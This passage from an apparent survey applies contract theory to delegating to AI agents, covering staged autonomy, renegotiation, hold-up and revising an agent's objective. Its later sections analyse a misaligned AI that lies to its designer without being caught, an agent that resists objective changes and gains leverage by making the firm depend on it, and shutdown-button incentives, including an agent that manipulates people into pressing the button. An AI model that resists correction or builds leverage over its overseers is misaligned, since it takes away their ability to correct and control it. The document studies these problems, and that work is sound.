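An agent that values control highly can claim to value it less, and so pay the designer less for it. To prevent this, the designer has to leave such agents a rent, which is larger the more control it gives to agents with lower types. The designer therefore gives those agents less control than it would if it knew every agent's type. Types begin at random between 0 and 1. In each later period, a fraction *ρ* of the old type carries over and chance adds the rest. The best level of control in period *t* is

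*q* = *γ*/(*γ* − *β*²) × (*η*ₜ − (1 − *η*₁)*ρ*^(*t* − 1) + *βā*),

provided the designer can reward the agent strongly enough for using its control. The term (1 − *η*₁)*ρ*^(*t* − 1) is the reduction that saves rent. It shrinks over time because the agent's initial type has less and less to do with its current one, so restricting later control does little to reduce the rent.

This example uses *β* = 2, *γ* = 100, *ā* = 0.6 and *ρ* = 0.5, and assumes that each agent's type stays constant by chance. The last column also shows how much control the designer would grant from the start if it knew the agent's type.

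| Agent's type | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.63 | 1.04 | 1.25 | 1.46 |
| 0.6 | 1.46 | 1.67 | 1.77 | 1.875 |
| 1 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

An agent of type 0.6 starts with 1.46 units of control and gradually approaches 1.875. The designer delays the rest to save rent, not to provide a safety margin. The model includes no harm from an agent's use of control, and the cost of granting control is the same for every agent, so the designer would delay in the same way even if it were certain that the agent would never misuse its control. The agent that values control most receives its full amount in the first period, which is the opposite of what a designer worried about power-seeking would want.

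The increases also do not depend on how well the agent uses its control, because the restriction shrinks at the rate set by *ρ* regardless. Tian's general framework allows the agent's aims to be part of its private type, but this application reduces the type to one number, the value of control. The result could help a firm negotiating with a supplier decide how quickly to expand a contract, but it gives little guidance on a deployed model's permissions, where the firm pays no rent in money and is mainly concerned about misuse.

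### Deciding without a record

Some decisions come too early, or matter too much, for the principal to build up a record of the AI's behavior first. Fudenberg and Liang consider a designer who decides once how much influence to give an AI that may be aligned or may want to cause as much harm as possible. The designer chooses which patient characteristics to show the AI, and the AI reports how they relate to the need for treatment. The designer's payoff is 1 for each patient treated correctly, −1 for each treated unnecessarily, and 0 for each left untreated.

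The designer can check the AI's report against existing data, but this does not keep a misaligned AI honest. Suppose the designer knows that 40% of patients need treatment and gives the AI a characteristic that divides all patients into groups of 40% and 60%. In the best case, everyone in the smaller group needs treatment and the AI reports this. The designer then treats exactly the right patients, for an average payoff of 0.4.

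A misaligned AI could instead report that two thirds of the larger group need treatment and nobody in the smaller group does. This also adds up to 40%, so the designer cannot detect the lie. The designer then treats the entire larger group, none of whom need it, and gets an average payoff of −0.6. If the designer had ignored the AI and treated nobody, the payoff would have been 0.

The designer can reduce this risk by limiting the share of patients the AI can influence. If only 25% of patients need treatment and the characteristic singles out 1% of them, the AI can cause the designer to treat at most that 1% by mistake. But it can also help only that 1%. As the share increases, the best-case payoff rises and the worst-case payoff falls by the same amount.

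In such a group, a designer who takes a weighted average of the best and worst cases gains nothing from a small trial. The designer should give the AI as much influence as is useful if the best case has a weight above one half, and none if its weight is below that. If an unnecessary treatment did nine times as much harm as a correct one did good, the weight would have to exceed 90%. The two cases also make the most optimistic and most pessimistic assumptions about how useful the characteristics are, so the weight on the best case is not simply the probability that the AI is aligned.

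This contrasts with Watson's models. A small first task is worthwhile in a long relationship because the result, or the agent's response to it, can improve later decisions. If the principal decides only once, a smaller task reduces the gains as well as the losses.

When the need for treatment is more evenly balanced, partial reliance can still be best, at an intermediate *hedge point* between full trust and none. A designer with several groups of patients who becomes more pessimistic about the AI should withdraw it from one group at a time, starting with those where nearly everyone or nearly no one needs treatment. Fudenberg and Liang also let the designer limit how informative the characteristics can be. If at most a third of patients need treatment, a moderately worried designer should choose characteristics that can show for certain that a patient needs treatment, but never that a patient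 doesn't.

### Trusting an agent with one kind of task

The AI in that model is either entirely helpful or entirely hostile, but many useful agents have aims that differ only partly from the principal's. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes when a principal should delegate to such an agent, considering how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its aims match the principal's, and its *reach*, meaning the decisions and options available to it.

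A principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision only if, after learning exactly what the agent believed and wanted, it would agree with the agent's ranking of any two options. This amounts to near-perfect alignment. The proof of this result assumes that the agent chooses consistently according to definite beliefs and aims, which real AI systems may not do.

Delegating one kind of decision requires much less agreement. In one of their examples, a principal is about to be offered a bet on rain and thinks the chance of rain is 50%. The agent puts the chance at 60% on days when it is certain to rain and 40% on days when it is certain to stay dry. The principal should let the agent decide whatever the price of the bet, even though the agent will sometimes turn down a bet that is certain to win.

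In another example, Bob is more averse to risk than Alice. Alice can open or leave a box that contains −400, 25, 100 or 225 with equal probability. She expects to lose 12.5 by opening it, so she leaves it. Bob can rule out one of the wrong values before deciding. If he decides for her, she expects to gain about 23, so she should delegate if he charges less than that. Herrmann and colleagues set his fee at 50 and still conclude that she should delegate, because they use a score that counts every loss the decision-maker avoids as a gain. After the fee, more of the boxes that Bob leaves closed would have been losses, so leaving them closed counts as a gain. In money, Alice would be about 27 worse off on average than if she had left the box alone.

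The range of options open to an agent can matter more than its accuracy or alignment. Suppose Alice can open three kinds of box, and Bob can open those three and two better kinds. They have identical aims and information, and each is equally likely to encounter any kind of box they can open. The average payoff is 0.67 if Alice decides and 1.9 if Bob does, so Alice could accept some difference in aims in return for the extra options. But as Herrmann and colleagues acknowledge, a wider range can also include options that are far worse for the principal.

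A firm that expands an agent's permissions has to decide again whether to trust it, because the agent will face different decisions even if its aims and beliefs stay the same. Suppose the firm has found that an agent handles refunds of up to $100 well, despite being slightly too generous. The same generosity might be expensive with refunds of up to $10,000, and larger refunds might attract fraud that the agent has never encountered.

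Herrmann and colleagues also suggest that a principal could learn from experience when to delegate. In each round, the principal either decides for itself or delegates, observes the result, and gradually favours whichever option has worked better. In their preliminary simulations, a standard learning algorithm converged on the better choice. They caution that trial and error is less useful as the stakes rise, since a single mistake may be unacceptable. The method also assumes that delegating has the same average result in every round. A misaligned agent that behaves well until the stakes are high enough violates this assumption, and each round of good behaviour would lead the algorithm to favour delegation more.

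## When renegotiation helps and when it harms

Many ways of motivating an agent require the principal to carry out a plan that it will later want to change. A threat of dismissal influences the agent before it acts, but once the agent has failed, dismissing it may only cost the principal money. If both would then prefer other terms, they can renegotiate the contract. An agent that foresees this will respond to the terms it expects to end up with, not those in the original contract.

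The survey *Contract Renegotiation in Models of Asymmetric Information* attributes such changes of mind partly to what the parties learn. At first, they may balance sharing risk against using resources well. Once they know how the risk turned out, they no longer have a reason to share it, and the terms meant for that purpose only hinder the use of resources.

### A threat that both parties would drop

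In the two-task example, the threat of losing the second task cut the first success payment to 12.5. But if the first task fails and the principal has no other agent, dismissing the agent would leave both worse off, so they agree to continue with a success payment of 25.

The agent can work out before it starts that it will get the second task whatever happens, so success on the first brings it only 12.5. Effort adds 0.4 × 12.5 = 5 to its expected pay and costs it 10, so it coasts. The principal expects 0.5 × (100 − 12.5) = 43.75 from the first task and 67.5 from the second, or 111.25 in total. With no threat and a payment of 25 per success, the principal would have expected 135.

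The milder threat of keeping the agent but paying it nothing for success on the second task fails for the same reason. Restoring the payment of 25 would raise the principal's gain on that task from 50 to 67.5 and the agent's from 0 to 12.5, so both would want to do so.

A contract is *renegotiation-proof* if the parties never reach a point where both would prefer to replace its remaining terms. Paying 25 for each success is renegotiation-proof and earns the principal 135 over the two tasks, and no other renegotiation-proof contract earns more. Whenever a task remains, both parties would undo any arrangement that promised the agent less than 12.5 for it, so the running account described earlier also loses its advantage if the principal has no replacement for the agent. Over four tasks, the principal's total falls from 282.8 back to 270.

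If the principal can replace the agent for free, its threat to do so after a failure is credible again. The principal now expects 67.5 from the second task whichever agent does it, so it gains nothing by forgiving a failure. The failed agent has no money to buy a second chance, and it can't credibly offer to work for less because it would coast if paid less than 25. The principal's total is therefore 146.25, as before.

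The threat of dismissal is only barely credible here, because a principal that had to spend even 1 on finding a replacement would rather keep the agent that failed. The threat is more credible if agents differ in ability. Suppose one agent in ten succeeds only half the time however hard it tries. After a failure, the chance that the agent is one of these rises from 10% to 36%, and a new agent is worth 7.7 more to the principal than the old one. The principal would then dismiss the old agent even if replacing it cost 7. This reason for dismissal disappears if the replacement is a new copy of the same AI model, because the copy has the same ability.

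### Insuring an agent that has already worked

The parties can also renegotiate after the agent has chosen its effort but before anyone sees the outcome. Fudenberg and Tirole (1990), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation in Agency Contracts*, analyse this case with a principal that can propose new terms. In their model, only the agent dislikes risk, and the principal has no evidence of how hard the agent worked.

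A contract has to expose the agent to some risk, because otherwise the agent would have no reason to work. Once the agent has chosen its effort, the risk serves no further purpose. A principal that was sure the agent had worked would then offer to replace the risky pay with a safe payment slightly below its average, and the agent would accept. But an agent that expects this offer has no reason to work. So if the contract can be renegotiated at this point, it cannot guarantee that the agent will work.

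The agent in the worked example does not mind risk, so it cannot show the effect. Suppose instead that an agent's utility from a payment *w* is ln *w*. It can get 20 elsewhere without effort, and it would need a sure 34.8 to make up for working hard. The cheapest contract that motivates it pays 40 after a success and 10 after a failure. These terms are worth a sure 34.8 to the agent if it works hard and a sure 20 if it does not, because 0.5 ln 40 + 0.5 ln 10 = ln 20. The principal pays a hard-working agent 37 on average, which is 2.2 more than the sure payment it would accept, because the agent bears risk.

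If the principal were certain that the agent had worked, it would replace these terms with a sure 34.8 and save the 2.2. It hesitates only if the agent may have coasted, because an agent that coasted would also take the safer terms and would be overpaid. For this utility function, Fudenberg and Tirole's condition for the principal to leave the contract alone becomes

*x*/(1 − *x*) ≤ 20(*p*₁ − *p*₀) / [(40 − 10)*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)],

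where *x* is the probability that the agent works, and *p*₁ and *p*₀ are the chances of success with and without effort. With 0.9 and 0.5, *x* can be at most 0.75. The agent has to coast a quarter of the time to keep the contract credible.

The best contract then offers a choice between a sure 20, which the agent takes if it coasted, and the risky payments, which it takes if it worked. In an earlier version of the paper, Fudenberg and Tirole (1988) suggest that this may explain why executives often have some say in how risky their pay is, and why their pay may not depend on how the firm does after they retire. They also show that the agent need not literally choose at random if agents differ slightly in how much they dislike effort, because those who dislike it most will coast and the rest will work.

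The same paper explains why economists can usually consider only renegotiation-proof contracts. If the parties are going to replace one contract with another, the principal might as well offer the replacement from the start. The replacement must be renegotiation-proof, because otherwise the principal would have proposed a better one. The argument assumes that the principal makes the proposals.

Who proposes the new terms can also change the main result. Wickelgren (2003), in *Moral Hazard and Renegotiation*, contrasts Fudenberg and Tirole's finding with work by Ma and by Matthews, in which the agent makes the offer and the original contract stays in place. Fudenberg and Tirole also note that the limit on effort disappears if the agent is indifferent to risk, as in the original worked example. There, once the agent has worked, a payment of 25 after success and a sure payment of 22.5 are worth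 the same to both sides, so neither gains by switching.

### Effort the principal can see but not prove

Renegotiation at the same moment becomes useful if the principal has seen some of the agent's work. An engineer who reads an AI agent's changes to a program may be able to tell that the agent was careful but be unable to prove it in court. A contract cannot make payment depend on the engineer's impression, because the firm could always claim to be dissatisfied.

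In *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, Hermalin and Katz (1991) find that renegotiation can then leave the parties better off. The original contract still pays 40 or 10 depending on the result, which a court can check. Before the result arrives, the principal sees what the agent did and offers to buy out the contract. An agent that worked values its contract at a sure 34.8, so it accepts that amount, while one that coasted values its contract at only 20. The agent's safe payment now depends on its effort, even though no document mentions effort and no court has to judge it.

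| Can they renegotiate before the result? | Does the principal see the effort? | How often the agent works | Principal's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Always | 53 |
| Yes | No | 75% of the time | 47.2 |
| Yes | Yes | Always | 55.2 |

The last figure is the first best for this agent, since the principal gets full effort and pays nothing for risk.

The buyout is simplest when the principal makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Edlin and Hermalin (2001), in *Implementing the First Best in an Agency Relationship with Renegotiation*, correct an error in Hermalin and Katz's proof for cases where the two sides share the gains from bargaining. Their version requires that some set of results be more likely under the desired action than under any other, and that the buyout payment rise by at least a fixed share of any increase in what the original contract would cost the principal.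 The contract can then set a large enough difference in pay between good and bad results that the agent does best by taking the desired action.

They point out two limits. First, if effort is hard to infer from results, the gap may have to be very large, with a payment from the agent after a bad result that a court might treat as a penalty and refuse to enforce. Large stakes also make smooth bargaining less plausible. Second, the agent's past effort must not affect how well it bargains. In their example, an agent that works hard has no energy left to negotiate, so no contract of this kind can motivate it.

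### Learning too much too soon

The principal may learn something from the agent's choices that makes both of them want new terms. Dewatripont (1989) studies this in labour contracts, where the firm knows how profitable it is and its workers do not. If both sides can commit not to renegotiate, the best long-term contract repeats the best one-period contract. If they cannot, information revealed under the contract creates opportunities to renegotiate, so they have to consider how much should be revealed and when.

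A simple example shows why less information can be better. A customer has two projects, one after the other, each worth 100. Nine in ten suppliers can do a project for 20 and the rest need 60, but the customer can't tell which kind it is dealing with. If the customer could commit to an offer, it would offer 20 per project and never raise it. Only low-cost suppliers would accept, leaving the customer a profit of 160 over the two projects, so its expected profit would be 0.9 × 160 = 144.

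Now suppose the customer cannot bind itself. If only high-cost suppliers refuse the first project, the customer learns from a refusal that it must pay 60, and it will pay that for the second project because it still gains 40. A low-cost supplier can therefore earn 40 by refusing the first project. To prevent this, the customer has to pay a low-cost supplier 40 per project instead of 20, and expects only 112 in total.

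The customer does better if it doesn't learn every supplier's cost. If one of the nine low-cost suppliers also refuses the first project, a supplier that refuses is equally likely to be low-cost or high-cost. Offering 20 for the second project then gives the customer an even chance of gaining 80, which is no worse on average than a certain 40, so it can keep offering 20. Low-cost suppliers therefore gain nothing by refusing, and the customer expects to gain 136.

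A court could prevent the pay cut that causes the ratchet effect by enforcing the original terms. But here the supplier is offered more pay and gladly agrees, and a court will not block a change that both sides have signed.

Tian's model of staged autonomy, which limits most agents' control at first to reduce their rent, faces the same difficulty if an agent's type never changes. Once the agent has revealed its type, the principal and agent could both gain by lifting the limit immediately, and agents that foresee this have less reason to report truthfully. The problem may disappear if types change at random over time. Battaglini finds in *Optimality and Renegotiation in Dynamic Contracting* that the best contract can then already be renegotiation-proof, even if each type is closely related to the last.

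### When short contracts are enough

A firm might avoid these difficulties by signing only short contracts. Fudenberg, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1990), in *Short-term contracts and long-term agency relationships*, ask when a series of short contracts can achieve as much as a long one. As Fudenberg and Tirole summarise it, renegotiation does not harm the parties if they know each other's preferences over contracts whenever they might renegotiate, and if the agent can borrow and save freely.

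The condition on borrowing matters because a long contract can spread an agent's rewards and losses over time, but an agent with good access to a bank can do this itself. In the worked example, an agent able to borrow 80 before each task, whatever its earlier results, would buy each project outright. The principal would get 160 from the two separate sales, and no long contract could give it more. The actual agent has no money and cannot borrow, so separate contracts bring the principal 135, and a long contract with a believable threat of dismissal brings more.

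The condition on knowledge fails when work has delayed effects. Fudenberg and Tirole describe an action that affects events for the next five years. Throughout that time, the agent knows something about the likely results that the principal does not, so they bargain with unequal information at every renewal. A customer has this problem when an AI agent writes software whose faults take years to appear, but not when it translates documents and the customer reads both languages.

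### Hold-up

Renegotiation can also lead to *hold-up*, in which one party uses a later negotiation to take the gains from an investment the other has already made. The risk of this can discourage a party from investing in the relationship.

*Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. A supplier can spend 8 to adapt a product to one customer, which raises its value to that customer from 10 to 22. Nobody else would pay anything for the product. The customer can see whether the supplier adapted it, but no court can verify this. Once the supplier has spent the 8, the customer offers a price of 1. The supplier accepts and loses 7, because refusing would mean losing all 8. A supplier that foresees this will not adapt the product, and the two miss out on a joint gain of 4.

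This can happen even if the customer does not have all the bargaining power. If the two always split the product's value equally, adapting it raises the supplier's price from 5 to 11, and that increase of 6 does not cover the cost of 8.

Courts cannot solve the hold-up problem by refusing to enforce any revised contract, because some revisions are sensible. If a supplier's costs have risen, a higher price may be the only way to save a useful deal. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* explains that courts have trouble telling such an adjustment from hold-up because they usually cannot verify the facts that distinguish the two. The parties can write a contract that resists hold-up, but it works only if they can commit to its provisions, which is the original difficulty.

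### The right to deliver

*Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (Nöldeke and Schmidt, 1995) proposes a simple remedy, an *option contract*. The supplier may choose whether to deliver. The customer pays one price if the supplier delivers and another if it does not, and the difference is the option price. The court needs to verify only whether the supplier delivered.

Suppose a supplier has to connect its AI system to a customer's records. Delivery will cost the supplier 10 if its preparations go well and 50 if they do not. The supplier can spend 20*s*² in advance to make the probability of the low cost equal to *s*. The system will turn out to be worth either 100 or 30 to the customer, with equal probability.

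If the system is worth 100, a low delivery cost saves 40. If it is worth 30, a low delivery cost makes delivery worthwhile and creates a gain of 20. A low delivery cost is therefore worth 30 on average. The parties do best jointly if the supplier prepares until the marginal cost of preparation, 40*s*, reaches 30, which gives a 75% chance of a low delivery cost.

Without a contract, a customer that can dictate the final price will pay only the supplier's delivery cost, so the supplier makes no preparations. If the supplier instead has the option to deliver at a price of 40, it gains 30 when its cost is low. When its cost is high, it will not exercise the option, and the customer will raise the price to 50 if the system is worth 100 to it. The supplier gains nothing at that price, so good preparations are worth 30 to the supplier as well.

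| Option price | Chance of low cost | Supplier spends in advance | Joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contract | 0% | 0 | 25 |
| 20 | 25% | 1.25 | 31.25 |
| 40 | 75% | 11.25 | 36.25 |
| 50 | 100% | 20 | 35 |

At a price of 50 the supplier prepares too much, because it ignores the chance that the customer will have little use for the system. The University of Helsinki lecture notes *Nöldeke-Schmidt-model* (2005) explain why some price in between always leads the supplier to invest the right amount, provided it has one best choice at each price. They also explain why the customer invests well. The supplier's return depends only on its own cost and the option price, so the customer keeps any extra value it creates. The parties can then use a fixed fee to divide the joint gain however they like.

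The remedy does not work for every investment. In the hold-up example, the supplier spends money to raise the product's value to the customer, not to lower its own cost. A right to deliver for 15 would bring the supplier 15 whether or not it had adapted the product. An option for the customer to buy at 15 would reward adaptation if the parties could not renegotiate, because the customer would buy only if the product was worth 22. But if they can renegotiate, the customer will let the option lapse and offer 1. Yao and colleagues cite a result by Che and Hausch that, for this kind of investment, a contract open to renegotiation may do no better than no contract.

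People are less ruthless than this predicts. In *Can Contracts Solve the Holdup Problem?*, Hoppe and Schmitz ran an experiment with 490 participants. Yao and colleagues report that sellers invested in 41.5% of pairs without a contract and in 67.2% of pairs in which the buyer had an option but could renegotiate. Hoppe and Schmitz suggest that the contract shapes what each side feels entitled to. Yao and colleagues found no such effect in the two language models they tested, so a firm that lets AI agents negotiate for it should not count on this effect.

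The option also assumes that both parties know in advance what counts as delivery. A court can check whether a supplier provided access to an AI system, but it may struggle to decide whether the system did what the customer needed. Setting the right price requires a good estimate of how preparation affects costs. Ordinary fixed-price contracts sometimes work as well as the option. Edlin and Reichelstein (1996) show that such contracts can lead both sides to invest efficiently under certain conditions if courts compel a party to perform instead of awarding damages.

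### Agreed changes and one-sided changes

All of these results assume that either party can insist on the existing terms. The theory applies with few changes to a company that supplies an AI system, because the company can refuse a new price, go to court or find other customers.

Fudenberg and Tirole's problem is mild for a large supplier, which can absorb the risk on one customer's contract, and more serious for a start-up with a single large client. Hermalin and Katz's result is useful to a customer that can tell when work is careless but cannot prove it, because the customer and supplier can agree on a price before the final results are in. If the supplier is well funded, its costs are known and faults show up quickly, monthly contracts should do nearly as well as one lasting several years. But a customer with no alternative supplier should not rely on threatening to leave to keep the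 price down, because the threat is not credible.

A supplier can also hold up its customer. Suppose a customer spends 30 on rebuilding its procedures around a supplier's system, which raises the value of next year's service from 50 to 100. If the supplier then raises the price from 40 to 100, the customer loses its 30. With a right to renew at 40, the customer would instead net 100 − 40 − 30 = 30, compared with 50 − 40 = 10 if it had changed nothing. The contract would also have to specify the model, or the supplier could make up for the lower price by providing a cheaper one.

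Many service contracts roll over from one period to the next with adjustments. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart find that such continuing contracts can reduce the cost of renegotiating, compared with both short and long ones. But parties who bargain fairly from the old terms find it hard to adjust when what each could get elsewhere changes. That is likely to be a problem in a market where a much better AI model may appear within months.

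Most of the problems in this section disappear when a developer trains a model, because the developer alone sets the reward and pays nothing for it. The developer therefore has no reason to spare a model that performed badly and saves nothing by making rewards less risky. A model that resisted changes to its goals would be a separate problem.

A firm that puts a model to work usually has the same one-sided power over the model's permissions. One clear advantage is that the firm can act on evidence that would never satisfy a court. If an engineer suspects that an agent has skipped its tests, the firm can restrict the agent that afternoon. But nobody can hold the firm to what it said it would do, so the main difficulty is the firm's self-restraint.

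Suppose a deployed model receives no money but behaves as if access to another task were worth 30 to it. The firm announces that it will withhold the second of two tasks if the first one fails. If the firm would follow through, effort on the first task adds 0.4 × 30 = 12 to the model's expected payoff and subtracts 10, so the model works. It coasts on the second task because it has nothing left to gain. The firm expects 90 + 0.9 × 50 = 135. But after a failure, withholding the second task would cost the firm 50, so it assigns the task anyway. A model that predicts this coasts on both tasks, and the firm expects only 100.

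The firm could give the second task to a new copy, which makes the threat believable again unless the model is pursuing a result that the copy would achieve just as well. Or it could keep a different model ready so that work continues if the first is suspended. It could also let someone outside the team decide when to restore access, since the team that needs the work will be the first to want an exception.

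A firm may also face the opposite temptation, to withhold a promised reward. If it promised a model wider access after a year of good conduct, then by the end of that year it already has the benefit of the good conduct, and granting the access would expose it to larger losses. If the model behaves as if there is only a 50% chance that the firm will keep its promise, the access has to be worth twice as much to motivate the same effort.

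A firm should keep the power to cut a model's access immediately, because it may discover that the model is dangerous. It can make restrictions instant and expansions slow, for example by requiring a second person's approval and a waiting period before anyone widens the model's permissions. The waiting period also makes it harder for the firm to abandon a gradual schedule for expanding access after a few good results. But because the firm can restrict access at any time, the access a model has earned is never guaranteed, so the prospect of future access will motivate the model less than a payment that a court would enforce.

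## Changing the objective of an agent that may resist

A developer that trains a model avoids most of the problems of renegotiation only as long as the model does not resist. Unlike payment and permissions, a new reward is meant to change the agent's aims. Developers have to make such changes repeatedly because the first objective nearly always leaves out something they care about.

### Revising an incomplete objective

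Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out how much harm such an omission can do and when revising the objective prevents it. In their model, a person cares about several features of the world but can include only some of them in a robot's objective. The features compete for limited resources, so beyond some point the robot can increase one only by reducing another. The robot steadily improves the features in its objective and gives no weight to the rest.

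Suppose an AI agent maintains a firm's software and has 100 hours of computing a day to divide between new functions and security. If it spends *x* hours on new functions and *y* on security, the result is worth √(*xy*) to the firm. The agent's objective covers only new functions, so it keeps moving hours away from security.

| Hours on new functions | Hours on security | Value to the firm |
|---|---|---|
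| 20 | 80 | 40 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 80 | 20 | 40 |
| 90 | 10 | 30 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The incomplete objective helps the firm at first, because security had more hours than it needed. This gain disappears once new functions take 80 hours, and beyond that point the firm would have been better off without the agent.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every omitted feature ends up at its minimum. This isn't always disastrous. If the law required at least 30 hours on security, the agent would stop at 70 and 30, which is worth 46 to the firm. But any objective that omits a feature is certain to eventually leave the person worse off than at the start, however the robot pursues it, if two conditions hold. First, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or undesirable, which is typical when each feature matters less the more of it there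 is. Second, at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very low. In their example of a content recommendation system, the designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community. Whichever two they include in the objective, the system ends up doing harm.

The objective should be revised before the harm outweighs the gain. If the agent moves one hour a day from security to new functions, the firm gains overall if it steps in within 60 days; at ten hours a day, it must step in within six. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's general guarantee likewise depends on the robot's speed multiplied by the time between revisions. At each revision, the person should name the features that currently add the most value per unit of resources. At the start of the example, one more hour is worth about 1 if spent on new functions and 0.25 if spent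 on security. At 50 hours each, one more hour is worth 0.5 on either, and the firm should tell the agent to stop moving hours.

With more features, the guarantee can stop holding before the person reaches the best allocation, because several features may be equally valuable at the margin and the objective cannot include them all. Revising the objective leads to the best allocation if the robot also leaves every unmentioned feature unchanged, but this is hard to ensure when there are many such features and nobody has listed them.

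The guarantee also assumes that the robot takes resources from an omitted feature only in order to use them on features in its objective. If it might wreck security for a trivial gain in new functions, running it even briefly could do great harm, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

The person cannot put every feature into the objective, but they must be able to see all of them and judge which matters most at the moment. In the example, suppose reports on security arrive 70 days late and the agent moves one hour a day away from security. On day 100 the firm sees an even split, but security has already had no hours for 20 days. Revising the objective every morning would not help. The damage in the bug-fixing example would cause the same difficulty, because it came to light too late to affect payment.

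Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to change its objective, but nothing in their model gives the robot a reason to cooperate.

### Buying out the old objective

An agent that cares about its present objective will judge any revision by that objective. The software agent is on course to spend 100 hours on new functions, so it would count a revision that fixes the split at 50 and 50 as a loss of 50 hours.

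Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare changing an AI's reward to renegotiating an incomplete contract, where the principal has to pay the agent to give up the old terms. They suggest that people may likewise have to "buy out" an AI that can resist the change. As in a contract, the original terms are the starting point for bargaining over new ones.

Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of blocking the revision and loses nothing by trying. If it resists, it expects 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 50 = 60 hours on new functions. The firm must therefore leave it 60 hours to get its cooperation, which reduces the value to the firm from 50 to 49.

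The agent can do better by first raising its chance of blocking the revision, perhaps by making the firm more dependent on it. If that chance rose to 60%, the agent could demand 80 hours for its cooperation instead of 60, leaving the firm with the value of 40 it started with. The agent would give up 5 hours' worth of new functions to get into this position. An objective that doesn't include bargaining power can therefore still reward the agent for acquiring it.

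Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that designers should think about later buyouts when they write the first objective, though they do not say how. One way would be to limit how much the agent can lose. If hours on new functions beyond 60 did not count towards its objective, better preparation would raise the number of hours it requires to cooperate only from 52 to 56. That gain of 4 hours would be less than the 5 it would give up to prepare.

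The agent's bargaining power comes entirely from its ability to obstruct the change, so a firm that makes obstruction impossible owes it nothing.

### Compensation without bargaining

The designer can also build the compensation into the reward from the start, so that the agent has nothing to bargain over. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, describe a corrective reward that an agent receives once, when its reward function changes from *R* to *R*′:

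*C* = *V*\*(*R*) − *V*(*R*′).

*V*\*(*R*) is what the agent could have expected to earn from then on without the change, and *V*(*R*′) is what it expects to earn under the new function. Adding the first term makes up for what the agent loses, and subtracting the second cancels anything it could gain by preparing for the new function in advance. For the software agent, *C* is 100 − 50 = 50, so its total is 100 whether or not the firm revises the objective. It therefore gains nothing by resisting, however likely it is to succeed. The correction is only a number in its reward, so it takes no hours away from security.

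Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that such an agent pursues *R* as well as it can until the change and *R*′ as well as it can afterwards. Their example is a robot that gives wristbands to adults at the door of a concert hall and later serves drinks to anyone wearing one. If it simply adds up its rewards from both jobs, it gives everyone a wristband so that it can serve more drinks. This earns it 0.99 per guest on average, compared with about 0.5 if it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough. A corrective reward when it moves to the bar cancels that advantage, so it gives wristbands only to guests who look old enough.

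The main weaknesses of this approach appeared in earlier work on a shutdown button. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system *corrigible* if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or switch it off. If the reward for shutting down is too low, the agent will try to stop people from pressing the button, and if it is too high, the agent will try to make them press it. The paper therefore adjusts the reward so that the agent expects the same reward whether or not anyone presses the button.

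An agent that is indifferent to the shutdown button has no reason to keep it working. Suppose the agent writes the software for machines on a building site. If making the machines obey the button takes even slightly more effort, the agent will not do it, no matter how dangerous it would be if the machines could not be stopped. Soares and colleagues report that Armstrong's own version avoids this failure but leads agents to act on false beliefs and take bad gambles.

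The adjustment also gives the agent a reason to have the button pressed after bad news. Suppose the agent will receive 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, so it expects 5. It could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, when the agent receives 10. Because the adjustment gives the agent as much after a press as it expects without one, it would now expect 10 whichever way the coin lands. An agent that could not reach its own button might do something destructive after each bad outcome so that people would press it.

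Armstrong and O'Rourke note that their corrective reward is also unstable, because an agent that deleted it would lose nothing on average. They suggest a small change to the formula that would give the agent a slight reason to keep the reward. Both methods also require the designer to control what the agent cares about, and choosing the reward does not guarantee that control with today's neural networks.

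### An agent that is unsure what people want

An indifferent agent has no reason to prevent correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when an agent has a positive incentive to let people switch it off. The paper's robot tries to do what is best for a human but is not sure what that is. It has a plan worth *U* to the human. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and wait for the human to let it continue or switch it off.

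A human who knows *U* and chooses rationally will allow the plan only if *U* is positive. Waiting is then worth the average of *U* with every negative value replaced by 0, which is never less than the average of *U*. The gain over acting at once equals the probability that the plan is bad multiplied by the average harm a bad plan would do. The human's decision is useful information, and the robot can get it only if the off switch works.

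Suppose the plan is worth 40 if it is good and −60 if it is bad. The last column of the table shows how often the human can make the wrong choice before the robot does better by acting at once.

| Robot's confidence that the plan is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Gain from waiting | Human error rate above which the robot acts at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 32 | 12 | 27% |
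| 95% | 35 | 38 | 3 | 7% |
| 99% | 39 | 39.6 | 0.6 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0% |

For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from waiting over its next best option as

Δ = *σ*²E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*|Pr(*C*).

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human allows a plan of value *U*, and *π*′ is how quickly that probability rises with *U*. *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is uncertain and the human responds strongly to the plan's value. The second is the robot's expected loss if the human overruled it at random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the solution to any beliefs and any pattern of human error.

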